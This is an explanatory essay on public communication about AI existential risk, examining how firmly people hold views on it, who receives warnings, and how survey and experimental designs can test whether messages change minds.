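# Who hears warnings about AI risk, and whose mind they change

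## The claim and what would test it

AI risk messaging is public communication warning that AI could cause serious harm. It includes talks, books, videos, adverts, open letters and news coverage. Much of it concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, prominent scientists and the heads of AI companies have joined the campaigners who had issued such warnings for years.

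One account of how the warnings work goes like this. Most people have never thought hard about AI risk, so a clear warning can win them over. People who have already made up their minds read and watch what agrees with them and shrug off the rest. That sounds like common sense, but it bundles together five claims about the world, and any of them could be wrong:

1. Many people hold weak views on AI risk.
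2. Warnings reach those people.
3. Once a warning reaches them, they change their minds more than other people do.
4. People with settled views choose sources that agree with them.
5. When people with settled views do meet an opposing message, they resist it.

The premises are also in tension. People with settled views include those who already fear AI, and they would find a book predicting extinction agreeable. If people do seek out sources they agree with, the book's audience should consist largely of the already worried, and most persuadable newcomers won't be in it. A campaigner could be right that newcomers are easy to persuade and still persuade very few of them.

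### The warnings since 2023

The current run of warnings began with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter's page shows 31,810 signatures. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

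The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, tried to reach the public with a book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. Bensinger, in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, described it as an attempt to raise the alarm "for the widest possible audience". He wrote that humanity was racing towards disaster because too few people knew of the danger and some who did were afraid of looking silly. He asked MIRI's existing friends and allies to pre-order, since pre-orders help decide the bestseller lists and 20,000 would almost guarantee a place. The plan was to sell first to people who agreed, so that their purchases would help the book reach people who had never heard of it.

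Campaigners disagree about what to tell those people. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, described a split between MIRI, which thinks the public is ready for a blunt, unhedged message, and more cautious reformers, who think a moderate tone keeps academia, industry and government listening. He noted that each side believes its honest opinion is also the better publicity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

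They wrote that in November 2025, and by the following September the warnings were much louder. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness" that week. President Trump responded that the danger is a hoax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*.

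### Direction, strength, familiarity and salience

Knowing that somebody is "worried about AI" tells you which side they take, but leaves out most of what matters for persuasion. It doesn't tell you the strength of their attitude, meaning how far it resists change and lasts over time. *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*, a study of stigmatising language, notes that two people can both judge a thing negatively but hold that judgement with quite different strength. Psychologists usually also count an attitude's impact as part of its strength. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* defines strong attitudes as those that endure and that affect what people do and how they process information. Endurance matters most for a claim about who changes their mind, so a settled view here means one that scores high on endurance.

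If a strong view means one that resists change, then "people with weak views move more" is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. The premise can be tested only if researchers identify weak views in some other way, before people hear the message. They can ask people how certain they are, how much the subject matters to them personally or how mixed their feelings are, and then see whether the answers predict who moves. The premise could fail this test. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field, notes that scholars long assumed that virtually every persuasion technique works better on weak attitudes, and it lists that assumption among those that later research has modified.

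Prior familiarity is how much a person has already heard of the arguments, whatever they concluded. It is hard to measure by asking people. Alexander compared people who think they know the case for AI risk to the many who "know" the *Odyssey* without having read a line of it, and thought most had picked up only a few stray sentences.

Salience is how important a person thinks an issue is compared with other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls around 60% of people had said they were concerned about losing control of AI. These findings are compatible, because a person can be concerned about many issues and act on only a few.

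Some invented people make the differences easier to see.

Joan, a retired software engineer, is the well-read sceptic. She has read the book and several replies to it, and she thinks the argument for extinction fails. If the claim is right, another talk will not change her mind. Derek drives a delivery van. When a pollster rings and asks how worried he is that AI could end humanity, he answers "very", though he had never thought about it before the call. The pollster records him as worried, but he may well give a different answer next month.

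Walter has read nothing about AI risk, but he is as firm as Joan and certain that killer machines belong in films. A researcher who sorts people by familiarity will class him as a newcomer, and one who sorts them by certainty will class him as settled. The claim therefore makes opposite predictions about him depending on which of the two the questionnaire measures. Ines, a doctoral student, knows the arguments on both sides well and changes her mind every few weeks. Derek and Walter are both newcomers, but the persuadable people may be Derek and Ines.

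Kath pre-ordered a book about AI risk, gave copies to her brothers, and will go to every talk on the subject. The talks can't convert her because she already agrees with the speakers. Her friend Tom shares her opinions and is just as certain, but he votes on rent and hospital waiting lists. A campaign that made AI Tom's top voting issue would have achieved something real, but a survey question about whether AI is dangerous would not detect it.

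### What each kind of study can show

Exposure is contact with a message, by choice or by accident, and uptake is a change of belief, concern or policy preference that the message caused. Exposure figures are easy to find. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the number of people who saw Coxon's posts at 100 million. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, closed on 20 September 2026, in which 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Neither figure measures whether anyone changed their mind. Measuring uptake requires a study that can separate the message's effect from other influences, and the common designs differ a lot in how well they do that.

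| Design | What researchers do | Which premises it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Single poll | Question one sample once | Whether views are weak (1), given the right questions; who reports having heard warnings (2) |
| Repeated polls | Put the same questions to new samples over time | Whether a group's opinion is stable (part of 1); whether more people report hearing warnings (2) |
| Before-and-after survey of an audience | Question people as they arrive and as they leave | Who came (2); a first hint of who moves (3) and who resists (5) |
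| Forced-exposure experiment | Assign people at random to see a message or something else | Who moves (3) and who resists (5) |
| Field experiment | Send a message at random to some people or places in ordinary life | Whether the message gets through (2); who moves or resists outside the laboratory (3 and 5) |

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Kath and Derek are both in that 73%, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them. Other questions help. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. That fits the idea that many views are weak, although Ines would also tick "not sure", and she has thought about it more than anyone. A single poll can't show that hearing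 the warnings made people worried, because worried people may follow the news more closely to begin with.

Repeated polls show how concern has changed over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The 19-point rise is a net change. Nineteen in every hundred liberals may have become worried while none stopped, or thirty may have become worried while eleven stopped. Some people may also have started or stopped calling themselves liberal. A panel, which polls the same people each time, would distinguish these possibilities, but it would not isolate the cause, because much else happened in those three years besides the warnings.

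A before-and-after survey ties a change in views to one message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk about the MIRI book this way, with separate questions on risk estimates, confidence, priorities and familiarity. The design's weakness is that it has no comparison group. Some people will give a higher answer after the talk because they sense what the speaker hopes for. People with weak views are also the most likely to answer the same question differently twice with no message in between, so part of what looks like persuasion among them may be inconsistency.

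Random assignment deals with most of this. In a forced-exposure experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees the message and who sees something unrelated. The two groups are then alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the message. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a similar study that compared how much different arguments for AI risk, and a control argument, changed people's estimates of the danger.

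To test whether newcomers move *more*, researchers must estimate the message's effect separately among newcomers and among people who already know the arguments, then subtract one from the other. If newcomers make up half the sample, the statistical error on that difference is twice the error on the average effect, and bringing it back down takes four times as many participants. The familiarity question is also better asked before the message. Kestin and Soares asked it only on the form that people filled in after the talk, when an hour of argument might have changed how much they thought they had known beforehand. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, participants first reported how much they had already heard against their belief. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a three-round conversation with an AI model, a single tailored message from it, or a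 chat on an unrelated subject, so the treatment could not have affected their earlier answers. The same procedure would work for AI risk.

Forced-exposure experiments have two limitations. The first is pretreatment, which means that participants encountered similar messages before the study began. If 69% of Americans had followed the slowdown story by late September 2026, most of any control group recruited that autumn had already encountered the warning, and the experiment would detect only the effect of further exposure. The second is that participants have to read the message. Walter reads it because the researchers put it in front of him, but in ordinary life he would have scrolled past.

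A field experiment also counts the people who ignore the message. Suppose a campaign posts the book to 10,000 households chosen at random from a list of 20,000. One recipient in ten reads it, and the readers' estimates of the danger rise by 10 percentage points. The average effect of the mailing across all 10,000 households is then 1 point, because nine in ten never opened the parcel. Dividing that 1 point by the one-tenth who read the book recovers the 10-point effect on the kind of person who reads it, provided that an unopened book changes nobody's mind. Effects of 1 point are hard to detect, though, and comparing the effect on newcomers with the effect on everybody else is harder still.

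None of these designs, in its plain form, can test whether people with settled views choose sources that agree with them. Experimenters who assign the messages remove the choice, and audience surveys begin after people have made it. People in the Harvard audience may have come to hear why AI will kill everyone because they enjoy hearing views they share, which is selective exposure. They may equally have come because they work nearby or subscribe to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list, through which the organisers publicised the event. When an audience mostly agrees with the message for reasons like these, rather than because people wanted agreement, communication researchers call it de facto selectivity. To tell the two apart, researchers have to record people's views first and then let them choose between items of the same length and quality that reach opposite conclusions. The choices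 should also include something unrelated to AI, since people like Derek would probably pick that.

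## How firmly people hold their views on AI risk

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers aren't real opinions. He used a survey that asked the same voters the same policy questions three times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated from votes on similar bills that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

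Switching answers doesn't prove that the first answer was empty, because people do change their minds. Converse concluded that some answers were empty from the pattern of the switching. If voters had been drifting from one real opinion to another, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, because opinions drift less in two years than in four. But the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers just as well. Converse could find only one plausible model that produces this result, in which some voters hold a fixed opinion and the rest have no opinion and answer at random every time.

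In that model, a share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else answers by coin toss. The share of people who take the same side in any two interviews is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 0.65 (thirteen in twenty) gives *s* = 0.30, so only 30% of the public has an opinion on the question. Anyone who switches sides between the first two interviews must be a coin-tosser, so half of the switchers should switch back at the third. A quarter of the coin-tossers, or 17.5% of the public, will give the same answer all three times by chance, and no pollster could tell them apart from the 30% with fixed opinions.

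Converse tested the model on a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He chose this question because it was abstract and nothing in the news had given anyone much reason to reconsider. The model fitted almost perfectly, and he estimated that fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion. It fitted other questions less well, and he allowed for a small third group who had truly changed their minds. Answers were steadier on jobs and race than on foreign aid, and party loyalty was steadier than any of them.

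Critics attributed the unstable answers to vague questions, which someone with a fixed opinion may answer differently on different days. Converse replied that people who had shown a particular interest in a subject elsewhere in the interview gave answers on that subject that were nearly as steady as party loyalty. This helps, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that everyone else strays for a while and then returns to a settled baseline. Kiley (2021) contrasts that account with one in which people update their views and the change lasts. People who stray and return would also produce Converse's pattern, since their 1956 and 1958 answers would predict their 1960 answers equally well.

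Researchers can use a dozen related questions, but not a single one, to tell whether someone has a stable view and sometimes strays from it or is only guessing. Averaging the answers cancels out the lapses of someone with a stable view, but an average of guesses doesn't reveal one.

### Measures of a firm view

Extinction from AI seems like the kind of issue on which Converse would expect many people to lack real opinions, because it is abstract and until recently most people had no reason to form a view on it. Since Converse's work, psychologists have developed more direct ways to measure how strong an attitude is, and four of them matter most here.

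| Measure | What researchers do | What a high score tends to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Ask how sure people are | Motivation to resist an opposing message |
| Importance | Ask how much the subject matters to people, or have them rank it against others | Whether the view has consequences for what they do |
| Knowledge | Ask people to rate their knowledge, or to list what they know | Ability to argue back |
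| Stability | Put the same question to the same people later | Nothing further, since lasting over time is part of what strength means |

These measures don't reliably go together. *Attitude Strength* concludes that researchers should treat them as distinct, and that even two measures of the same thing, such as rated knowledge and listed knowledge, sometimes barely correlate. In one experiment it describes, students read arguments for a new university internet policy, then took a quiz that the researchers had rigged to be easy or very hard. The researchers told them that their score reflected how much thought they had given the arguments. Students who took the easy quiz were more certain of their view and more willing to act on it, though they hadn't thought any harder. People can likewise be certain of their views on AI after very little thought.

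Being certain of a view doesn't always make it harder to change. In three experiments, *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* found that raising people's certainty made them harder to persuade when their attitude was one-sided and easier to persuade when it was ambivalent, meaning that they saw both good and bad. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol note in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* that certainty and ambivalence each have a mixed record as predictors of which opinions last.

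Ambivalence about AI is common. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. Those figures total 121%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. If the experimental results apply here, confident people in this group could be easier to persuade than hesitant ones.

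### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

Views on AI risk look weakest in how important people consider the issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The 25% in the title are those who thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

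About 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top (the 27% minus the 25%), which is roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction. Another 4% of voters ranked AI near the top without expecting extinction, or about one in eighteen of everyone else. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true gap between the two groups could be nothing or a good deal larger. Even so, believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to make surprisingly little difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

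These voters may not really believe in the risk of extinction. Or they may believe in it but expect it to be far off, since the reported question didn't specify when it would happen, and a person who expects extinction in 200 years can reasonably vote on rent. Others may think that no politician could prevent it. The Argument's editors thought the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. The poll also came before the September calls for a slowdown, which may have since raised AI's ranking.

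Opponents of the extinction warnings also talked about priorities, at least in 2023. An earlier survey had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities surveyed a new sample, asked the 31.2% who disagreed for their reasons, and sorted the replies by theme.

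| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Some people gave more than one reason. About 7% of the whole sample (23.4% of 31.2%) flatly denied that AI would cause extinction. Many of the others who gave reasons objected to AI being listed with nuclear war, which someone can do while still thinking AI is dangerous. The "not yet" group based their view on what AI could do at the time. One of them pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. A view based on an observation like that could change with the next product release, however firmly the person holds it until then.

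It's also easy to give a reason when an interviewer asks for one. Those who agreed with the statement mostly repeated that AI was a risk, which is what someone who had formed the view a few seconds earlier would write.

Few studies have directly measured how certain people are about extinction. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience how confident they were in their own risk estimates. The average before the talk was 2.72 on a scale of one to five, so even people who chose to spend an evening on the subject were only moderately sure of their views.

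### What wording does to the answers

If people have no fixed view, small changes to a question should change their answers a lot. An example from June 2026 is the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which asked them to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Support for the ban therefore depended heavily on the alternative, and campaigners on either side could truthfully quote the figure that suited them.

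This doesn't prove that opinion is weak, because a voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would answer this way every time. The same preferences would explain the results on local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative came with safety rules. The AI Policy Institute reads its results as a stable preference for regulation, with support for federal oversight between 59% and 78% across eight versions of the question. That seems right about the broad direction, since people answering at random would have split evenly.

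People seem to hold their views on the details less firmly. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, while 21% chose the ban, which is a similar proposal. The two proposals differ in what they would halt, but part of the gap probably comes from the form of the question, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are given no alternative.

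A comparison between pollsters supports the same conclusion. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults around the start of April whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, and 31% were in favour, 40% against and 30% unsure. Ten weeks later, the AI Policy Institute also offered intermediate options, and 16% chose to bar states from regulating AI. The samples differ, but a reader who saw only one of these polls would get quite a different idea of public support from a reader who saw only the other.

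In the YouGov survey, more people had a view on AI in general than on legislation. 8% were unsure whether AI would be good or bad for society, while 30% were unsure about state laws. The 8% depends on the answer options, since another 17% chose "neither positive nor negative". Stated probabilities of extinction can also shift with the answer format. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and warned that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

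### What predicts concern

People's views on AI have been harder to predict from their age, income and politics than their views on many political questions. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reported a study of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about each of 16 problems, including misinformation, job losses, weaponised drones and superintelligence. The researchers averaged the ratings and tried to predict the average from twelve characteristics, including age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI.

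Together, the twelve facts about each participant explained about 8% of the variance in concern, so knowing all of them would barely improve a guess at how worried someone is. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. Self-rated knowledge did not predict concern, in either a straight-line or a curved relationship. But only one participant claimed no knowledge and only ten claimed to be experts, so the study provides little evidence about people at either extreme.

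The 8% may mean that people hold real views that don't follow the usual social lines. It could also mean that the answers are mostly noise, which nothing can predict, but the rest of the data are evidence against this. Random answers would not be related to each other, yet all 16 ratings rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People who worried about scams tended to worry about superintelligence too.

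Some of that agreement may come from how people tend to answer surveys. All 16 items asked about a problem, so a person who ticks "very concerned" out of politeness would score high on all of them. *Attitudes towards AI*, which developed a twelve-question scale of general attitudes, tested for a related effect by wording half of its questions positively and half negatively. Wording accounted for about 21% of the variation the answers shared, and a general attitude towards AI accounted for the other 79%.

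Polls disagree about how much concern over AI varies with age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of 10 and 11 June 2026, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. Less than a fortnight later, Pew Research Center asked American adults a similar question and found 55% concerned among those under 30 and 59% among those 65 or over. The two polls used different age bands, samples and answer options, but an age gap of 32 points in one and four in the other is still a poor basis for claims about what young people think.

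### Following the same people

Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) allows a longer view. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. These are the shares who were more concerned:

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
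| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Views changed quickly between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. That period included the launch of ChatGPT and the first open letters. Since then, concern has risen by 13 points among the youngest adults and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, while the other two groups have changed little. Because these shifts partly cancel out, the overall figure has changed much less.

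Changes of opinion can also cancel out inside each age group, as they nearly did in Converse's data, where a third of individuals changed sides while overall opinion barely moved. Only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can detect this. Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on AI opinion, and the gap remains even where pollsters have the means to fill it. The 2026 figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which drew 3,488 adults from a standing panel, but the published trend compares whole age groups from year to year and does not follow individuals. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) also reports only separate totals for two rounds of the same AI questions, in February–March and June–July 2026.

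A few smaller studies do follow individuals. *Attitudes towards AI* gave its twelve questions to 150 students at a German university and again about 31 days later. The two scores correlated at 0.804, or about 0.9 after correcting for measurement noise with the study's reliability figures. The students therefore held fairly stable views rather than guessing at their answers. But they were mostly young women on one social science course, and a month is a short time. In Greece, *Artificial Intelligence Attitude Scale* (2026) reports very good reliability for a shorter scale, also given twice, to members of the general public.

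Views are less steady over a longer period. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same people three times over more than a year. On a five-point scale, average positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17, even as people reported depending on AI more. Both scores rose slightly between the first and second surveys, then fell between the second and third. Because both fell, the results don't fit well with the idea that the public is steadily moving toward one view of AI. Some people could still have grown much more worried without it showing in these averages.

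None of these studies asked about extinction, the subject of most of the warnings. Other panels exist, but they don't seem to fill this gap. For example, *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, a six-wave project at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, concerns trust in AI systems and willingness to use them. No published study seems to have run Converse's test on beliefs about extinction by asking the same people, months apart, how likely they think AI is to cause it.

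### Firm unease and loose beliefs

This leaves room for an alternative to premise 1, which is that people may have a firm general unease about AI but no firm view on extinction. The unease would explain why the 16 concerns move together, why the students' scores hardly changed in a month, and why large majorities support some kind of safety rule. The lack of a firm view on extinction would explain why voters who call it likely still rank AI below nearly everything else.

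One experiment appears to show that people hold firm beliefs about a more specific risk, automation. UC Merced reported that Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, randomly assigned people in March 2024 to read that human-level AI was either close or distant. Those who read that it was close were not significantly more alarmed about automation and did not demand new policies. Menon and Zhang called beliefs about automation risk "stubborn". Job losses are a more familiar worry than extinction, though, and readers who doubted the dates or didn't care about them could have been unmoved without holding strong opinions.

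The competing reading fits the evidence better than the idea that the public has no views at all, and it changes what premise 1 can support. If someone's belief about extinction is loose but they already dislike where AI is going, they aren't equally open to arguments from both sides. *Attitude Strength* reports that attitudes based on emotion tend to last longer than those based on reasoning, and that opposing something sometimes produces a stronger attitude than supporting its alternative. If that holds for AI, Derek the van driver might switch from "very" worried to "somewhat" next month, but he would seldom say "not at all". A warning could easily raise his estimate of the danger, while a reassuring talk from an AI company would first have to overcome his unease.

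## Who hears warnings about AI risk

People with weak views on a subject tend not to follow it, so warnings may not reach them. The best-known evidence comes from the American presidential election of 1940. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's *Erie County Study, 1940* followed voters from May to November in an Ohio county of about 43,000 people, divided almost evenly between farming and industry. It covers their voting intentions, political information and use of the news media.

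According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, the study's interviewers called at every fourth house in May, and the researchers then drew four matched samples of 600 people. They interviewed one sample every month and each of the others only once more, in July, August or October. This let them check whether repeated questioning changed people's answers, and they found that it made little difference.

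The researchers also asked people to rate their interest in the election. Nearly two-thirds of those with a great deal of interest had chosen a side by May, before either party had picked its candidate, and only an eighth waited until late in the campaign to decide. Less interested voters decided much later. They were the people a campaign could still win, but they paid little attention to its speeches, editorials and radio talks. About 8% of voters switched from one candidate to the other.

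If AI follows the same pattern, Derek the van driver can be persuaded partly because he has never paid attention to the subject, and he won't pay attention to the next book about it either.

Some of the Erie results are more encouraging for campaigners. Many people decided late because they were torn, such as prosperous Catholics, whose wealth inclined them to the Republicans and whose religion inclined them to the Democrats. People who are torn can still be interested. Ines, the doctoral student, is torn in this way and probably hears every warning. The campaign also created some of its own audience. As it intensified, people became more interested and followed it more closely, which increased their interest further. About 14% of voters went from undecided to the candidate predicted by their income, their religion and whether they lived in town or country. But voters had to decide by election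 day, and warnings about AI come with no such deadline.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller built a model around this tension between attention and openness. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller 1992) starts from the premise that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, and therefore in what reaches them. To change someone's mind, a message must be received, meaning the person comes across it and takes it in, and then accepted. The chance that it changes their opinion is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received.

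People who follow politics are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept one that clashes with their leanings, because they are better at spotting the clash. Masaryk University's course handout *Zaller's RAS Model* quotes Zaller's rule that people resist such a message only to the extent that they know enough to see the clash. Someone who doesn't know that an argument comes from the other side therefore has less reason to reject it.

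The table gives an example, with invented numbers, of a warning that conflicts with people's leanings. The last two columns show the same groups during very heavy news coverage.

| Attention to the subject | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change | Chance of receiving, heavy coverage | Chance of change, heavy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
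| Middling | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

In ordinary times, the middle-attention group moves most. Members of the low-attention group would accept the message four times in five, but four in five of them never receive it. In a forced-exposure experiment, where everyone receives it, the low-attention group would move by 0.80. This group is the best audience only for a campaigner who can get its members to listen, though researchers might reasonably conclude from the experiment that it is the best audience in general.

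Heavy coverage changes the ranking outside the laboratory too. In Zaller's model, attention matters less when a message is intense and familiar, because even inattentive people then hear it. In the table, heavy coverage raises the low-attention group's chance of changing their minds from 16% to 48%, without making them any more persuadable. The high-attention group's chance hardly changes, since nearly all its members had already heard the message.

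Researchers before Zaller had split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the idea to people exposed to two opposing flows of communication. If warnings about AI get more coverage than the rebuttals, a half-attentive person may hear only the warnings, while a well-read sceptic hears both. Half-attentive people could then move towards whichever side gets more coverage, whatever the quality of its arguments.

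### A test in Canada

Canadians fought their 1988 election almost entirely over a free trade agreement with the United States, which the governing Conservatives supported and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used interviews with 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days, to test the two stages separately. They counted a voter as having received the parties' messages if the voter knew which parties and leaders wanted closer ties with the United States.

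Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew the parties' positions, compared with 30% of the least aware third. This gap didn't change significantly as the campaign went on. Voters' own leanings made no difference to whether they knew the positions, so there was no sign that people were failing to take in messages from the side they disliked. Most voters had called free trade the most important issue from the start, yet only three in ten of the least aware third could place the parties on a closely related question. But knowing a party's position is a harder test than having heard that there is an argument.

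Dobrzynska and Blais found less support for the acceptance stage of Zaller's model. The model predicts that well-informed voters will divide according to their leanings more sharply than other voters, but they found no such difference. Among voters inclined against the deal, the estimated chance of supporting it fell over the campaign by 66 percentage points for the least aware and 55 points for the most aware. They noted that the model is hard to refute because a defender could always argue that the messages were more familiar or more intense than they had assumed.

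Suppose, in the example above, that attention doesn't lower acceptance and that everyone who receives a warning has an even chance of accepting it. The chances of changing their minds in ordinary times are then 0.10, 0.30 and 0.475, from the least to the most attentive group. The reception half of the model, which is the better supported half, is enough to make inattentive people the least likely to change their minds.

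Twenty years later, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still judged the model's core sound but thought his book had neglected opinions that political leaders can't easily shape. He drew on Converse's idea of issue publics, groups of people who hold strong opinions on one narrow subject and may care little about other issues. AI may well have its own issue public. A software developer who never votes can know the arguments about extinction better than someone who follows elections closely, so it is safer to measure people's attention to AI than their attention to politics.

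### How an audience fills with people who agree

Suppose a town of 1,000 people hosts a public talk about whether AI will kill everyone. Six hundred residents have weak views on the question, 200 are already worried, and 200 dismiss the idea. One in ten of the worried residents attends, as does one in a hundred of the others.

| Group | Residents | Share who attend | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
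| Weak views | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Already worried | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Dismissive | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 28 |

Worried people make up a fifth of the town but 20 of the 28 listeners, or 71%. Even if the speaker persuades all six listeners with weak views, the other 594 townspeople with weak views won't have heard the speaker.

A talk on AI risk can draw mostly worried people even if none of them went looking for agreement. They may attend because they think the subject is important or because a friend in a local AI group sent them the notice. People who dismiss the risk may stay home because they think the talk isn't worth their time, just as most people skip talks on astrology. This is de facto selectivity. We can't tell from attendance alone whether selective exposure, in which people seek out messages they agree with, is also at work.

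People with weak views would be scarce even if the audience weren't dominated by people who agree with the speaker. If the dismissive were as keen as the worried, 20 of them would come to argue. The two camps would then be equal in number, but the six listeners with weak views would make up 13% of the audience instead of 21%. If the speaker instead spoke for ten minutes at a village fête that 5% of every group attended, 30 of the 50 listeners would have weak views, the same proportion as in the town. Messages that people come across by accident reach an audience much more like the general population than messages they choose to hear.

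Forms of AI risk messaging differ widely in how much choice they leave the audience. Readers have to buy a book and spend several evenings on it. A documentary takes less time, but viewers still have to choose it, while an advert or a news bulletin can reach people who were waiting for something else. Sales and viewing figures count contacts, and they can't show how many of the 600 were in the audience unless somebody also asks what its members believed beforehand.

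### Who knows about AI

Surveys suggest that audiences interested in AI tend to be more worried about it, though the difference is smaller than in the imaginary town. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked 1,397 American adults how much they thought they knew about AI and how concerned they were about it.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Share of adults | Very concerned | Not concerned at all |
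|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 14% | 50% | 10% |
| A good amount | 31% | 39% | 5% |
| Just some | 34% | 35% | 7% |
| Hardly anything | 19% | 31% | 15% |

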